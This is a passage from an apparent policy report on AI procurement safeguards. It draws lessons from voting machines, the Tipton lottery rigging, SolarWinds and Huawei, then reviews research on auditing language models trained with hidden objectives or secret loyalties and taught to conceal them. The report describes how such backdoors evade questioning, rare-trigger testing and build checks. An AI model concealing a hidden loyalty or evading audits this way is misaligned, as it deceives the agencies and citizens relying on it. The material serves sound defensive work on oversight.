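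The flaw threatened ballot secrecy, which Georgia's constitution guarantees, but did not let anyone change votes, according to *Georgia election board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* (Thanawala, 2026). Officials could also reduce the risk without changing the software. They told counties to remove some of the data Springer had used, and the Republican Party proposed shuffling the ballots. An agency with a flawed but pinned AI model could similarly stop using it on sensitive files while it reviewed a replacement.

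The State Election Board nevertheless voted to require the update. Board member Carolyn Roddy called it "irresponsible" to use machines with known vulnerabilities, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia election board approves push for voting machine updates before midterms* (2026). The resolution required the secretary of state to make forensic images of the drives first, which would preserve the old version for investigators. The benefits agency in the earlier example had no such copy. WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026) reports that copies would also go to the US Justice Department and other agencies. After years of false claims about rigged elections, who receives the copies matters a great deal, because someone could misuse a preserved version politically or study it for weaknesses.

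Late changes also carry risks. On 3 November 2026, scanners in all but one municipality in Westchester County, New York, failed to accept ballots. Katz attributed the failure to a programming update (*Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’*, 2026), while O'Bier reported a problem with the barcode on the ballots (*Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the update did not match the barcodes. Officials kept the paper ballots and were still counting them the next day (CBS News, *Ballots in Westchester County being counted after scanner issue on Election Day*, 2026).

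Whoever controls approval has power over which systems officials can use. In autumn 2025 the EAC began reviewing machines that ran commercial software no longer supported by its makers. Free Speech For People (2025), a campaign group, feared that the commission was following President Trump's orders. Retiring unsupported software makes sense for security, but an approval body needs fixed procedures because of suspicions like this one. Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* argues that the EAC must follow the process in its manual, under which a supplier can respond, fix the problem and appeal. A system stays certified while the EAC investigates it. This protects suppliers from arbitrary decisions, but it would be a poor rule for an AI model suspected of a secret loyalty. GSA's clause is better for that case because it lets an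 agency suspend a model at any time.

### What expert reviewers found in certified systems

In 2007 California Secretary of State Bowen commissioned the University of California to examine the state's certified voting systems. She published draft criteria for the review and took comments from counties and suppliers. The researchers then studied source code and attacked machines made by Diebold, Hart and Sequoia, and found serious weaknesses in all three companies' systems. An attacker with access to one Diebold machine could plant a virus that might spread through memory cards to the county's central computer and on to other machines. Earlier studies had described some of the weaknesses.

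Bowen withdrew the systems' approval that August and restored it with strict conditions, including limits on the use of touch screens. Suppliers and county officials objected that the researchers had source code and did not face the physical safeguards of a real polling place. The objection is fair if the attacker is an ordinary voter, but an employee of the supplier would also have the code and could plant a change before the machines reached a polling place.

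In the review, several expert teams with the source code quickly found serious problems that certification had missed. The problems were accidental weaknesses, not a function planted to change votes. Even so, the review is a good argument for letting independent specialists examine a deposited AI model and go beyond a standard test.

### Why AI models are harder to check

VotingWorks has gone further than escrow by making its code public, and was the first company to seek federal certification for a voting system built on publicly viewable code, according to Levine (2025), in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?*. A skilled person can read the instructions in voting software, but nobody can read an AI model's weights that way, even if the developer publishes them.

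A voting machine also has a narrow task with a known right answer. Officials can mark 1,000 test ballots, work out the correct totals in advance and compare them with the machine's. But the benefits agency's assistant might write many acceptable versions of the same letter. If one letter is slightly less helpful, the cause could be a secret loyalty, a poor prompt or chance.

Paper ballots make the biggest difference, as long as people can read the votes on them and officials check the machine's count against them. If software misrecords 2% of ballots and auditors compare 150 randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's records of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same for a county with 50,000 ballots as for one with five million, whether or not anyone has tampered with the software.

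The nearest equivalent for the benefits agency would be to have caseworkers handle some files without seeing the assistant's answers and then compare the results. If the assistant's secret loyalty affected one file in 10,000, caseworkers would need to redo about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and even then they might not recognise the bias. Auditors have a better chance of detecting a rigged election, because whoever rigs it usually has to change enough votes to alter the result, whereas a secretly loyal assistant might only need to change the advice in a single file.

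## The rigged lottery software: a hidden function that passed certification

A lottery case involved deliberate rigging, which was not proven in any of the voting machine cases. Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplies games and equipment to US state lotteries. He wrote software that drew predictable numbers on a few evenings a year, and it went into use even though an outside company checked the association's code. The first known rigged draw was in 2005. Investigators found the hidden function about ten years later, on machines that Wisconsin happened to have kept.

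The case is the best evidence for preserving old versions. Its implications for version pinning are less clear, because the rigged file may never have been in the code that the outside company reviewed.

### How the generator worked

Some lotteries draw winning numbers with a computer called a random number generator instead of numbered balls. According to the Houston Press, Tipton wrote the software for the association's generators and built the machines, which member states bought. Wisconsin received three in autumn 2004 and used them for games including Megabucks, in which players choose six numbers from 49 and each set has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot.

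The rigged part was a single library file, which the main program called on to produce its numbers. Special Agent Dorinda Freymiller's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), filed by Wisconsin, lists three conditions that had to hold before the file did anything unusual:

- It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, or a day earlier in a leap year).
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday, the days of Megabucks draws.
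- It was after 8 p.m.

When all three conditions held, the file calculated two starting values from facts Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. A formula then turned those values into the winning numbers. At all other times, the generator produced random numbers as it should.

Tipton could narrow down the winning numbers, but apparently not to a single set. For the Megabucks draw of 29 December 2007, he gave his friend Robert Rhodes between 160 and 400 sets of numbers, the Houston Press reports. Rhodes bought tickets around southwest Wisconsin and won. With 400 sets and no inside knowledge, his chance of winning would have been about 1 in 35,000.

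The information below about affected draws comes from Freymiller's complaint and, for draws outside Wisconsin, mainly from Dale Culler's *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017). Culler sued the association after buying tickets for rigged draws.

| Draw | What happened | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005, Colorado Lotto | Tipton's brother Tommy won, and a friend claimed the prize for him | $568,990 |
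| 29 December 2007, Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot and took a smaller cash sum | $783,257 after tax |
| 22 November 2008 and 27 May 2009, Wisconsin Megabucks | The numbers were predictable, but no known associate of Tipton won | Nothing known |
| 29 December 2010, Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes had the winning set but lost his nerve and did not play it | Nothing |
| 29 December 2010, Kansas 2x2 | Tipton's associates held two winning tickets | $44,000 |
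| 29 December 2010, Hot Lotto, a multi-state game | Tipton bought the winning ticket for a $16.5 million jackpot | Nothing |
| 23 November 2011, Hot Lotto, ticket sold in Oklahoma | A friend of Tommy Tipton claimed the prize | $907,715 |

The payments total about $2.3 million. When Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017, he, his brother and Rhodes were to repay $2.2 million, according to FOX6's *Mastermind of lottery fraud admits he rigged jackpots*.

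### What the outside check missed

The association normally sent the code for new machines to an outside company for verification before a lottery used them. Freymiller's complaint does not describe what the company tested or what the association asked it to leave out, so it doesn't show whether the company did its job badly. But the design of the rigged file shows which tests would have failed to detect it.

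The three conditions held together for an average of only about three and a half hours a year, always in the evening. At any other time, the generator produced properly random numbers, so testing its output would not have revealed the rigging, however many draws the tester ran. Even on a rigged evening, the numbers would probably have looked random to anyone who did not know the formula.

A tester could have exposed the function by setting the machine's clock to each evening of several years and running every draw twice under identical conditions. The chance of two Megabucks results matching by coincidence was 1 in 14 million. The test would have taken little effort, but someone had to suspect that the date mattered.

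The reviewers seem never to have received the rigged file, in which a careful reader would probably have noticed instructions that checked for three particular days. Herb Delahanty, a consultant who analysed Wisconsin's machines, compared the rigged file with the original and concluded that the association had submitted a different file for verification. The ABA Journal and Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* also reported, from Iowa court filings, that someone had installed the code after a security firm's review. Bruce Schneier highlighted the same point in *Hacking Lottery Machines*.

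Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had compiled the software in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had slipped in his own file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. Rhodes was repeating what Tipton had told him and hoping for leniency, but his account fits Delahanty's comparison.

A checksum, like a hash, is a number calculated from a file's contents. Simple checksums are meant to catch accidental errors, and a programmer can often make an altered file match the original's checksum by adjusting a few unused bytes. If the auditor relied on a simple checksum, Tipton could easily have hidden the swap. He could not have matched a strong hash such as SHA-256 this way.

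Tipton also had later opportunities. He helped update Wisconsin's software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won, and the lottery sometimes gave him remote access for maintenance. The draw dates are weak evidence that the file arrived with the 2007 update. Wisconsin already had the machines on 23 November 2005 and 27 May 2006, two draw days that match the rigged dates, but neither is among the four affected draws that Delahanty identified. However, two later matching dates, in November 2011 and May 2012, are also missing from that list, so it may be incomplete.

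### What pinning would have frozen

Pinning would have helped only if Wisconsin had pinned the code that the outside company reviewed. If the company had sent the lottery a strong hash of that code, and someone other than Tipton had compared it with a hash of the code on the machines, the two would not have matched. The lottery could then have found the rigged file before it paid Rhodes.

If the lottery had instead recorded the hash of whatever was on the machines when they arrived, and Tipton had already made the swap, every later check would have matched. A strict rule against changes would then have protected the fraud, because replacing the rigged file would have broken the rule. The same would be true if the reviewed code had contained a hidden function all along and the reviewers had missed it, which is the more worrying possibility for an AI model.

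According to Rhodes, Tipton said that the rigged code would spread to other machines when the association copied the software onto them. One bad build could therefore reach several states, each of which might have regarded its copy as the standard version. Similarly, a developer that built several government products from one compromised model might spread a loyalty through all of them.

The association kept the two Hot Lotto computers in locked cases in a glass-walled room, under constant video surveillance and with no internet connection. Staff tossed a coin to decide which computer's numbers to use. These measures made it hard for a stranger to interfere with a draw, but Tipton had written the software, built and delivered the machines, updated them and overseen their security. The surveillance was also poor. When Tipton entered the room in November 2010 to change the clocks, the cameras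 recorded only about one second in every minute, and a colleague and old friend of Tipton's kept the archived recordings in his own basement.

Change control would have had the same weakness, because a lottery that required notice of every update would have received many of those notices from Tipton.

### The machines that Wisconsin kept

Tipton was caught because of the Hot Lotto ticket, which he bought at a convenience store in the Des Moines area six days before the draw. Lawyers tried to claim the $16.5 million for an anonymous trust in Belize, but the Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released the shop's video, and several people who knew Tipton recognised his voice.

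Iowa tried Tipton in July 2015 without any trace of the rigged code. The association had retired and wiped the computers used in the draw. Prosecutor Rob Sand suggested that Tipton had installed a self-erasing program from a memory stick. Tipton's lawyer argued that Sand was treating the absence of the code as proof that it had existed. The jury convicted Tipton, and an appeals court upheld the tampering conviction on what it called "circumstantial evidence", according to Courthouse News.

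Wisconsin had taken its three machines out of service in autumn 2013 and locked them in storage without wiping them. State investigators collected them on 25 September 2015. In A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), Sand recalled that every other machine the investigators had found from around 2010 had been wiped.

By January 2016 the analysts had worked out the three conditions, identified four affected Megabucks draws and compared the rigged file with the original. Delahanty recreated the conditions of each draw on the original machines and all four times got the same numbers the lottery had drawn years earlier, although even one match by chance was implausible.

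The Wisconsin machines also helped investigators correct Sand's theory that the rigged program erased itself. The file was still there almost eight years after Rhodes's win. The theory may have been wrong for Iowa too, but the computers there had been wiped, so no one can check. Without a preserved copy, investigators had to guess how the fraud worked, and a wrong guess could have helped free a guilty man or convict an innocent one.

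Investigators connected the file to Tipton through his work on the machines, Rhodes's statement and eventually Tipton's guilty plea, since a preserved copy does not show who altered it. Tipton later sued to overturn his sentence, arguing that an Iowa Supreme Court ruling had removed its legal basis, according to We Are Iowa.

Evidence can also come too late. In that June 2017 ruling, the court held that Iowa should have dismissed the original tampering charge because the state filed it after the three-year time limit and had not shown that it investigated diligently enough to qualify for an extra year (Justia, *State v. Tipton*, 2017). Prosecutors still had other charges, and Tipton pleaded guilty six days later.

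The clearest lesson for AI contracts is to keep the version that was in use for years after it is retired. An ordinary code deposit might have contained only the clean file. Wisconsin's machines were better evidence because they had made the draws. The clean file was also valuable, because comparing it with the software on the machines showed that someone had replaced it. An escrow of model weights meant as evidence would need both the approved copy and the one in service.

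Wisconsin seems to have kept the machines by luck, which agencies should not rely on. Under GSA's clause, contractors delete custom work by default when a contract closes, so an agency worried about tampering should tell its contractor in writing, at the start, to keep it.

### A reviewer who cheated

Ronald Harris looked for flaws in gambling machine software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state's casino regulator. In the early 1990s he used his access to source code to alter slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. An ordinary player would almost never enter that sequence by accident.

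His ring won jackpots in Las Vegas, Reno and Lake Tahoe. In January 1998 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison, telling him, "the depth of your betrayal was complete", according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven-year prison term*.

Harris later turned to keno, a game in which a computer draws numbers much as in a lottery. He found a weakness and, instead of reporting it, exploited it by writing a program to predict the numbers. A hash check might have caught the altered slot machines, but it could not have caught the keno scheme, which left the casino's approved software unchanged.

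An examiner with access to deposited weights could do the same. A phrase that activated a secret loyalty could be worth a great deal to a foreign intelligence service, and an examiner who found one could report the model as clean. Dividing the key to the deposit would not prevent this, because the examiner has to see the weights to do the work. A better protection would be a second team from another organisation that examines the same version and reports separately. The contract should also require a hash of the file before and after each examination, in case the examiner alters it.

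### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Tipton's generator posed much the same problem for testers as a model with a narrow loyalty would. But the lottery investigators had several advantages that an AI examiner would lack.

Analysts were able to translate the rigged file from the compiled form that computers run back into three plain conditions. An AI model's weights contain no readable line such as a check for day 363, so examiners have to try inputs or study the model's internals. Researchers are still testing how often such audits find a hidden objective.

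The lottery software also had a much smaller range of possible triggers than an AI assistant has. A computer can test all of the roughly 3,650 evenings in a decade, but nobody can test every document that a caseworker might give to an assistant.

Rerunning a draw also gave the investigators a clear answer, because a lottery machine should never produce predictable numbers. If an examiner reran version B on an old case file and got the same slanted letter, that would help show that version B wrote it, but would not show that anyone intended the slant.

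Finally, the lottery fraud left a trail because someone had to collect the money. Harris also needed someone to collect, and casino staff in Atlantic City grew suspicious when his accomplice tried to cash a large keno ticket. But if the benefits agency's assistant quietly favoured one company, that company would gain from the resulting decisions without having to claim anything.

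## SolarWinds and Huawei: when reviewed code is not what customers run

Eddie Tipton rigged lottery software he had written himself, but the Texas company SolarWinds did not know that intruders had added hidden code to the updates it released in spring 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, received one of these updates. SolarWinds had announced and signed them as usual. Its stored source code was clean, so an ordinary escrow deposit would have been clean too. British reviewers had the source code for equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but they struggled for years to show that it matched the software running in British networks.

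Depositing an AI model's weights avoids part of this problem, because testers can run the same file that customers use. But agencies that stay on an old version to avoid a bad update also miss security fixes, and experience with software suggests that missing fixes is often the greater risk.

### A harmful update from an unknowing supplier

SolarWinds' Orion software lets technicians monitor an organisation's whole computer network from one screen. The US government attributes the SolarWinds attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Russia denies. The dates below come mainly from GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) and *Cybersecurity* (2022).

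| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | The earliest date given for the break-in at SolarWinds |
| Autumn 2019 | The intruders add harmless test code to Orion as a trial run |
| February 2020 | They begin adding a hidden means of remote access |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases three versions that contain it |
| November 2020 | The security company FireEye detects intruders in its own network |
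| 13 December 2020 | The federal cybersecurity agency CISA orders agencies to act |

SolarWinds estimated in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021) listed the number of compromised federal agencies as nine. They included the State, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security departments, according to The Week's *NASA, FAA reportedly among 9 federal agencies targeted in alleged Russian cyberattack*.

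Orion did not need internet access to work, and the hidden code could not reach the intruders from a server without it. Isolating an AI model in the same way would stop it from sending files to an outsider, but the model could still give its users slanted advice.

FireEye found the hidden code only because the intruders had used it against FireEye. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the search in GBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020). Staff inspected thousands of computers and traced the earliest sign of trouble to an Orion server, but found nothing wrong with it. They then took apart the update, which had more than 18,000 files, and worked through millions of lines of reconstructed code. Mandia said most companies could not have done this.

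### Whether the contract measures would have helped

An agency that stayed on a version from before March 2020 would have avoided the hidden code. But versions released after June were also clean, according to the chief executive's testimony, *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021). An agency that pinned the April version would have kept the hidden code until December, while one that kept updating would have replaced it sooner.

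A rule to wait six months before installing any update would not have protected an agency from the March release, because the agency would have installed it in September, three months before anyone exposed the attack. Waiting also works only if other customers install the update sooner. If FireEye had followed the same rule, the discovery would probably have come later.

Advance notice of the update would have done very little. In the release note, quoted in NPR's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*, SolarWinds promised "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", and it had no reason to think this was incomplete. A 30-day notice period would have delayed installation by 30 days and given the agency an accurate description of everything in the update except the malicious code.

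Re-review had a better chance, as the Justice Department nearly showed. Schneier (2023) quotes Wired's account in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. In late May 2020, the department noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. It brought in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant, and investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but the company's engineers found no vulnerability in their code. Contact with the company ended in July with the cause still unknown, and the department bought Orion in August.

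A customer saw a real warning sign during a trial, asked capable people about it and still approved the product. SolarWinds' engineers could not have found the added code if they looked only at their source code. A secret loyalty in an AI model would be even harder to notice, because a slanted summary does not produce unusual network traffic.

Source-code escrow would have given false reassurance. The intruders added code during the build, the automated process that turns source code into the finished program, and left the company's stored source code unchanged. An examiner could have read every line of a complete, up-to-date deposit and found nothing wrong. The deposit would have helped only if someone had independently built the program from it and compared the result with the version customers were running.

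The update's digital signature did not reveal the tampering either. A signature shows that a file came from the supplier and has not changed since it was signed, but SolarWinds signed the file after the intruders had altered it. Ramakrishna told the Senate that such signing practices "have proven to be inadequate". Checking the file against the supplier's hash would not have revealed the change, because that hash would also have come from the altered file.

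GAO found that agencies differed in how much data they had preserved, which limited the evidence available to the investigation. The White House required the compromised agencies to have their clean-up independently reviewed. An agency that finds a disloyal model could sensibly take the same precaution.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain had a standing arrangement for inspecting a supplier's code. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to reduce the risks of using Huawei equipment in national telecommunications networks. Huawei owns the centre, but the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversees its technical work. The head of the NCSC chairs an oversight board set up in 2014, and a Huawei executive is deputy chair.

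By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They completed 39 product evaluations that year, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Auditors from Ernst & Young had no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. The arrangement resembles sending examiners to inspect an AI model on its supplier's premises. The centre's staff could start work without waiting for an insolvency or other release condition.

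Even with this access, reviewers struggled to establish what they were reviewing. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, an account of the board's 2018 findings, reported that the NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have "repeatable builds", so that the centre could routinely match installed software to the source code it held. That year the centre was working with Huawei on four products with build problems. Huawei had corrected one, but operators had not yet deployed the corrected version, according to Data Center Dynamics' *HCSEC Huawei's involvement in UK networks cause for long-term increased risk*.

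In March 2019 the board reported "no material progress" on the problems it had raised the year before and said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Converge Digest's *UK raises software engineering concerns in security evaluation of Huawei* describes a build process that lacked integrity from start to finish and included tools that did not always produce the same output from the same input.

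The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Guo Ping, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the report confirmed that there were no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). That conclusion was too strong, because reviewers who cannot match a program to its source code cannot rule out an addition made during the build. Careless engineering also makes sabotage easier to hide, since any suspicious difference between two files may have an innocent cause.

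The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that Huawei's work on matching the files had advanced as expected during 2020, but the centre's findings still showed no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security. The government had already announced in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was US sanctions, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips and would have left reviewers assessing redesigned products.

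### Reproducible builds

The software remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The main steps are:

1. The supplier records the exact source code, compiler version, settings and outside components.
2. It removes innocent causes of variation, such as the date, folder names and the order in which the compiler reads files.
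3. At least two parties build the program separately.
4. They compare the hashes of their results with the hash of the version customers receive.

If the hashes differ, somebody investigates before release. An independent build of this kind would have exposed the code added to Orion, and probably Tipton's substituted file.

SolarWinds adopted much of this after the attack. From January 2021 it used two builds to check compiled programs against their source files, according to its paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022). It later moved to three build environments with separate login credentials, so that an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. This should work well against outsiders, but to guard against the company's own leaders, a customer would want an escrow agent or government laboratory to do one of the builds.

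Reproducible builds show only that a program came from particular source code, so they would not expose a function hidden in that code. The hashes will also match if all the builders use the same altered compiler.

### Why weights are easier to match and harder to trace

The SolarWinds intruders attacked the step that turns source code into the finished program. Testers study an AI model's behaviour mainly by running its weights, and customers use those same weights. An agency that deposits the deployed weights in escrow therefore has the right file to examine, but if the supplier hosts the model, the agency still has to confirm that the supplier is running that file.

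An intruder could add examples to a training run without changing the developer's stored data. The developer could then check that data and find nothing, much as SolarWinds' source code looked clean. An escrow deposit of the training data and code would contain no trace of the attack either. The finished weights would contain the loyalty that the added examples trained into the model, so depositing them would preserve the evidence, even if examiners could not yet recognise it.

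The serving software around the weights is still ordinary code, and suppliers can make its builds reproducible.

It is much harder to check that the weights came from the training data the developer describes. The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to train the model again. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token of training text. A model with a trillion weights, all used for each token, would need 1.2 × 10^26 calculations to train on 20 trillion tokens. At 400 trillion calculations per second per chip, 10,000 chips would take almost a year. At $4 per chip per hour, that would cost about $330 million. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which might cut the cost to a tenth, but that is still far too much for a routine check.

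The second model would probably not match the first anyway. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the answer. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again leave 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101 after rounding. Thousands of chips working together may add their results in a different order each time, and every small difference affects later training. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but they would also need the same chips, software and data to reproduce the first model.

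A more practical check would repeat only part of the training. If the developer saved a checkpoint at each of 1,000 equal stages, an examiner could rerun ten stages chosen at random for about $3.3 million. If the intruder had interfered in only one stage, the examiner would have a 1% chance of picking it. If attackers prefer to add a loyalty late, it would make more sense to rerun the last few stages, or the post-training for a single update. Even if the results matched exactly, the check would not expose poisoned examples that were in the stored data from the start.

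### The cost of keeping an old version

The remedy for the SolarWinds attack was another update, which weakens the case for installing fewer updates. SolarWinds had fixes ready within three days of learning of the attack. On 30 December, CISA told users that the National Security Agency had verified that the fixed version removed the known malicious code. An agency with a rigid 30-day review would have had to keep running the compromised version into January or turn Orion off.

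Three months later, Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, including copies that federal agencies ran on their own servers. The US government linked the attackers to China. GAO notes that the intruders could install tools that kept working after the customer fixed the original flaws, so a late fix might block new intrusions without removing attackers who already had access.

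Old components also lose support. In 2018 Huawei's reviewers worried about third-party software whose long-term support was due to end in 2020, after which newly discovered flaws might go unfixed. Election officials face a similar problem when recertification delays a patch.

An invented example suggests how to weigh the risk of a malicious update against the risk of delaying a fix. Suppose an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a malicious addition, and a 30-day review would catch half of such additions. The review then reduces the agency's risk by 0.05 percentage points. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the update fixes, and the agency has a 0.1% chance of being hit each day, waiting 30 days adds a risk of about 3%, or 60 times as much. For an update that only changes a model's tone, waiting adds almost no risk, so the review is worth doing.

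The evidence for AI models is thinner. A pinned model does not degrade, but people keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards, and a prompt that works today will probably work next month if nothing changes. For instance, a customer that had frozen the whole of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have received the filter that Anthropic later added. Newer versions are not always safer, though, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. There appear to be no public figures comparing attackers' success rates against pinned and regularly updated models.

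### An exception for emergency fixes

A contract can let a supplier install urgent fixes before the agency reviews them. The fixes to Fable 5 and Grok 4 did not require new weights, so this exception could cover filters and written instructions but leave new weights subject to full review. A filter that only blocks answers could still favor someone, for example by suppressing complaints about a company, but it could not write slanted advice.

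An attacker would have good reason to use the exception. An insider could report a real flaw and supply a repair that also contains a malicious change. An outside intruder could wait for an emergency and alter the fix without the supplier's knowledge, much as the SolarWinds intruders altered routine updates. The agency would be under pressure to install the fix quickly, and refusing would look irresponsible.

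Several terms would reduce this risk:

- Someone outside the supplier confirms that the flaw exists and is urgent.
- The supplier changes only what the repair requires and provides the old and new files.
- The agency keeps both versions and records when it switched.
- An independent reviewer examines the fix within 14 days, and permission to use it expires if the review does not happen.

The contract should also limit how often a supplier can use the exception without further approval. If each emergency fix can run for 14 days before review, six fixes a year could leave an agency using unreviewed changes for 84 days, almost a quarter of the year.

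If the fault is in the weights, the agency may have to return to an earlier approved version. This works only if that version lacks the fault and the supplier can still run it.

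## Experiments on finding hidden objectives when a model is reviewed

A right to review a new model before using it protects an agency only if the reviewers can find any hidden objectives someone has added. Researchers have tested this by planting such objectives in models and asking people or other AI systems to find them. Auditors who can only question a model often fail, especially when the hidden behaviour is narrow. Access to the weights helps in some experiments but not others. Comparing the new version with the old one has produced some of the most promising results, but only someone who has kept the old version can do it.

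### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern for later work in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They taught a model 52 false claims about reward models, which are programs that score an AI model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model learned to exploit these supposed biases, and the researchers then trained it to conceal that it was doing so.

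Four teams tried to find the objective without knowing what it was, and three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The policy newsletter Policy Gradients reports that auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers, as most outside auditors do. Lamerton and Roger note that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, could recover the objective.

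Only four teams took part, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The planted objective affected everyday requests for recipes and computer code. A team without the weights would have much less to notice if a loyalty affected only files about one company.

Training data may be the easiest place to look for hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. A reviewer could easily check so few conversations. However, attackers can write training text that looks harmless, and an intruder who alters a training run may leave the stored data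 clean.

### Audits of secretly loyal models

Lamerton and Roger's experiment with models that secretly favoured one politician is the closest test yet of the kind of hidden loyalty a government might face. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, to encourage extreme acts that would help the politician, but only when users already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked such views, and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

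The auditors tried five techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or having the model write the user's side of a conversation, and collected 30 answers for each technique and model. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what activated it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result came from questioning one model directly, which revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers. Many other combinations of technique and model still revealed nothing.

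An auditor who did not know the beneficiary could test every plausible one. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 400,000 conversations. At an assumed $1 each, including the AI systems that conduct and grade them, the audit would cost $400,000 for every new version, and the right beneficiary might not be on the list. Grading is also difficult because, given extreme enough prompts, even models that had not been trained to be loyal sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare each candidate with similar people or companies.

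Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours. They built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

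With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse, and one that pushed models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have.

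The best tools relied on outputs, which complicates the lesson from the four teams. But they needed unusual access, such as having the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, or dictating the first words of its answer. A hosted service may not allow these, whereas an examiner with the weights can run the model in any way. For an agency with ordinary access, 35.5% is the more relevant figure. It is too high in one respect, because an agency would not know which of ten guesses was right. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, would probably do better.

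The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and had been trained more effectively not to confess. An attacker would presumably choose the training methods that produced the hardest models.

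Auditors can also accuse a harmless model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked one of its teams to find models that deliberately did badly on certain tests. The team received five models, two that did this and three decoys. Some had distracting habits, such as switching languages. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team classified only one of the five correctly. An agency with similar results might reject a good update and approve a bad one.

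### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Tests of a model's outputs can find a hidden behaviour only if one of them contains the trigger, as Bulut writes in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). If one prompt in a million activates the behaviour, the chance that a single random prompt misses it is 0.999999, and the chance that 100,000 independent random prompts all miss it is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%.

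The table shows how quickly the problem grows. It assumes answers of 500 tokens at $15 per million tokens.

| Share of prompts that activate the behaviour | Chance that 100,000 random tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 30,000 | $225 |
| 1 in a million | About 10% | 3 million | $22,500 |
| 1 in a billion | About 0.01% | 3 billion | $22.5 million |

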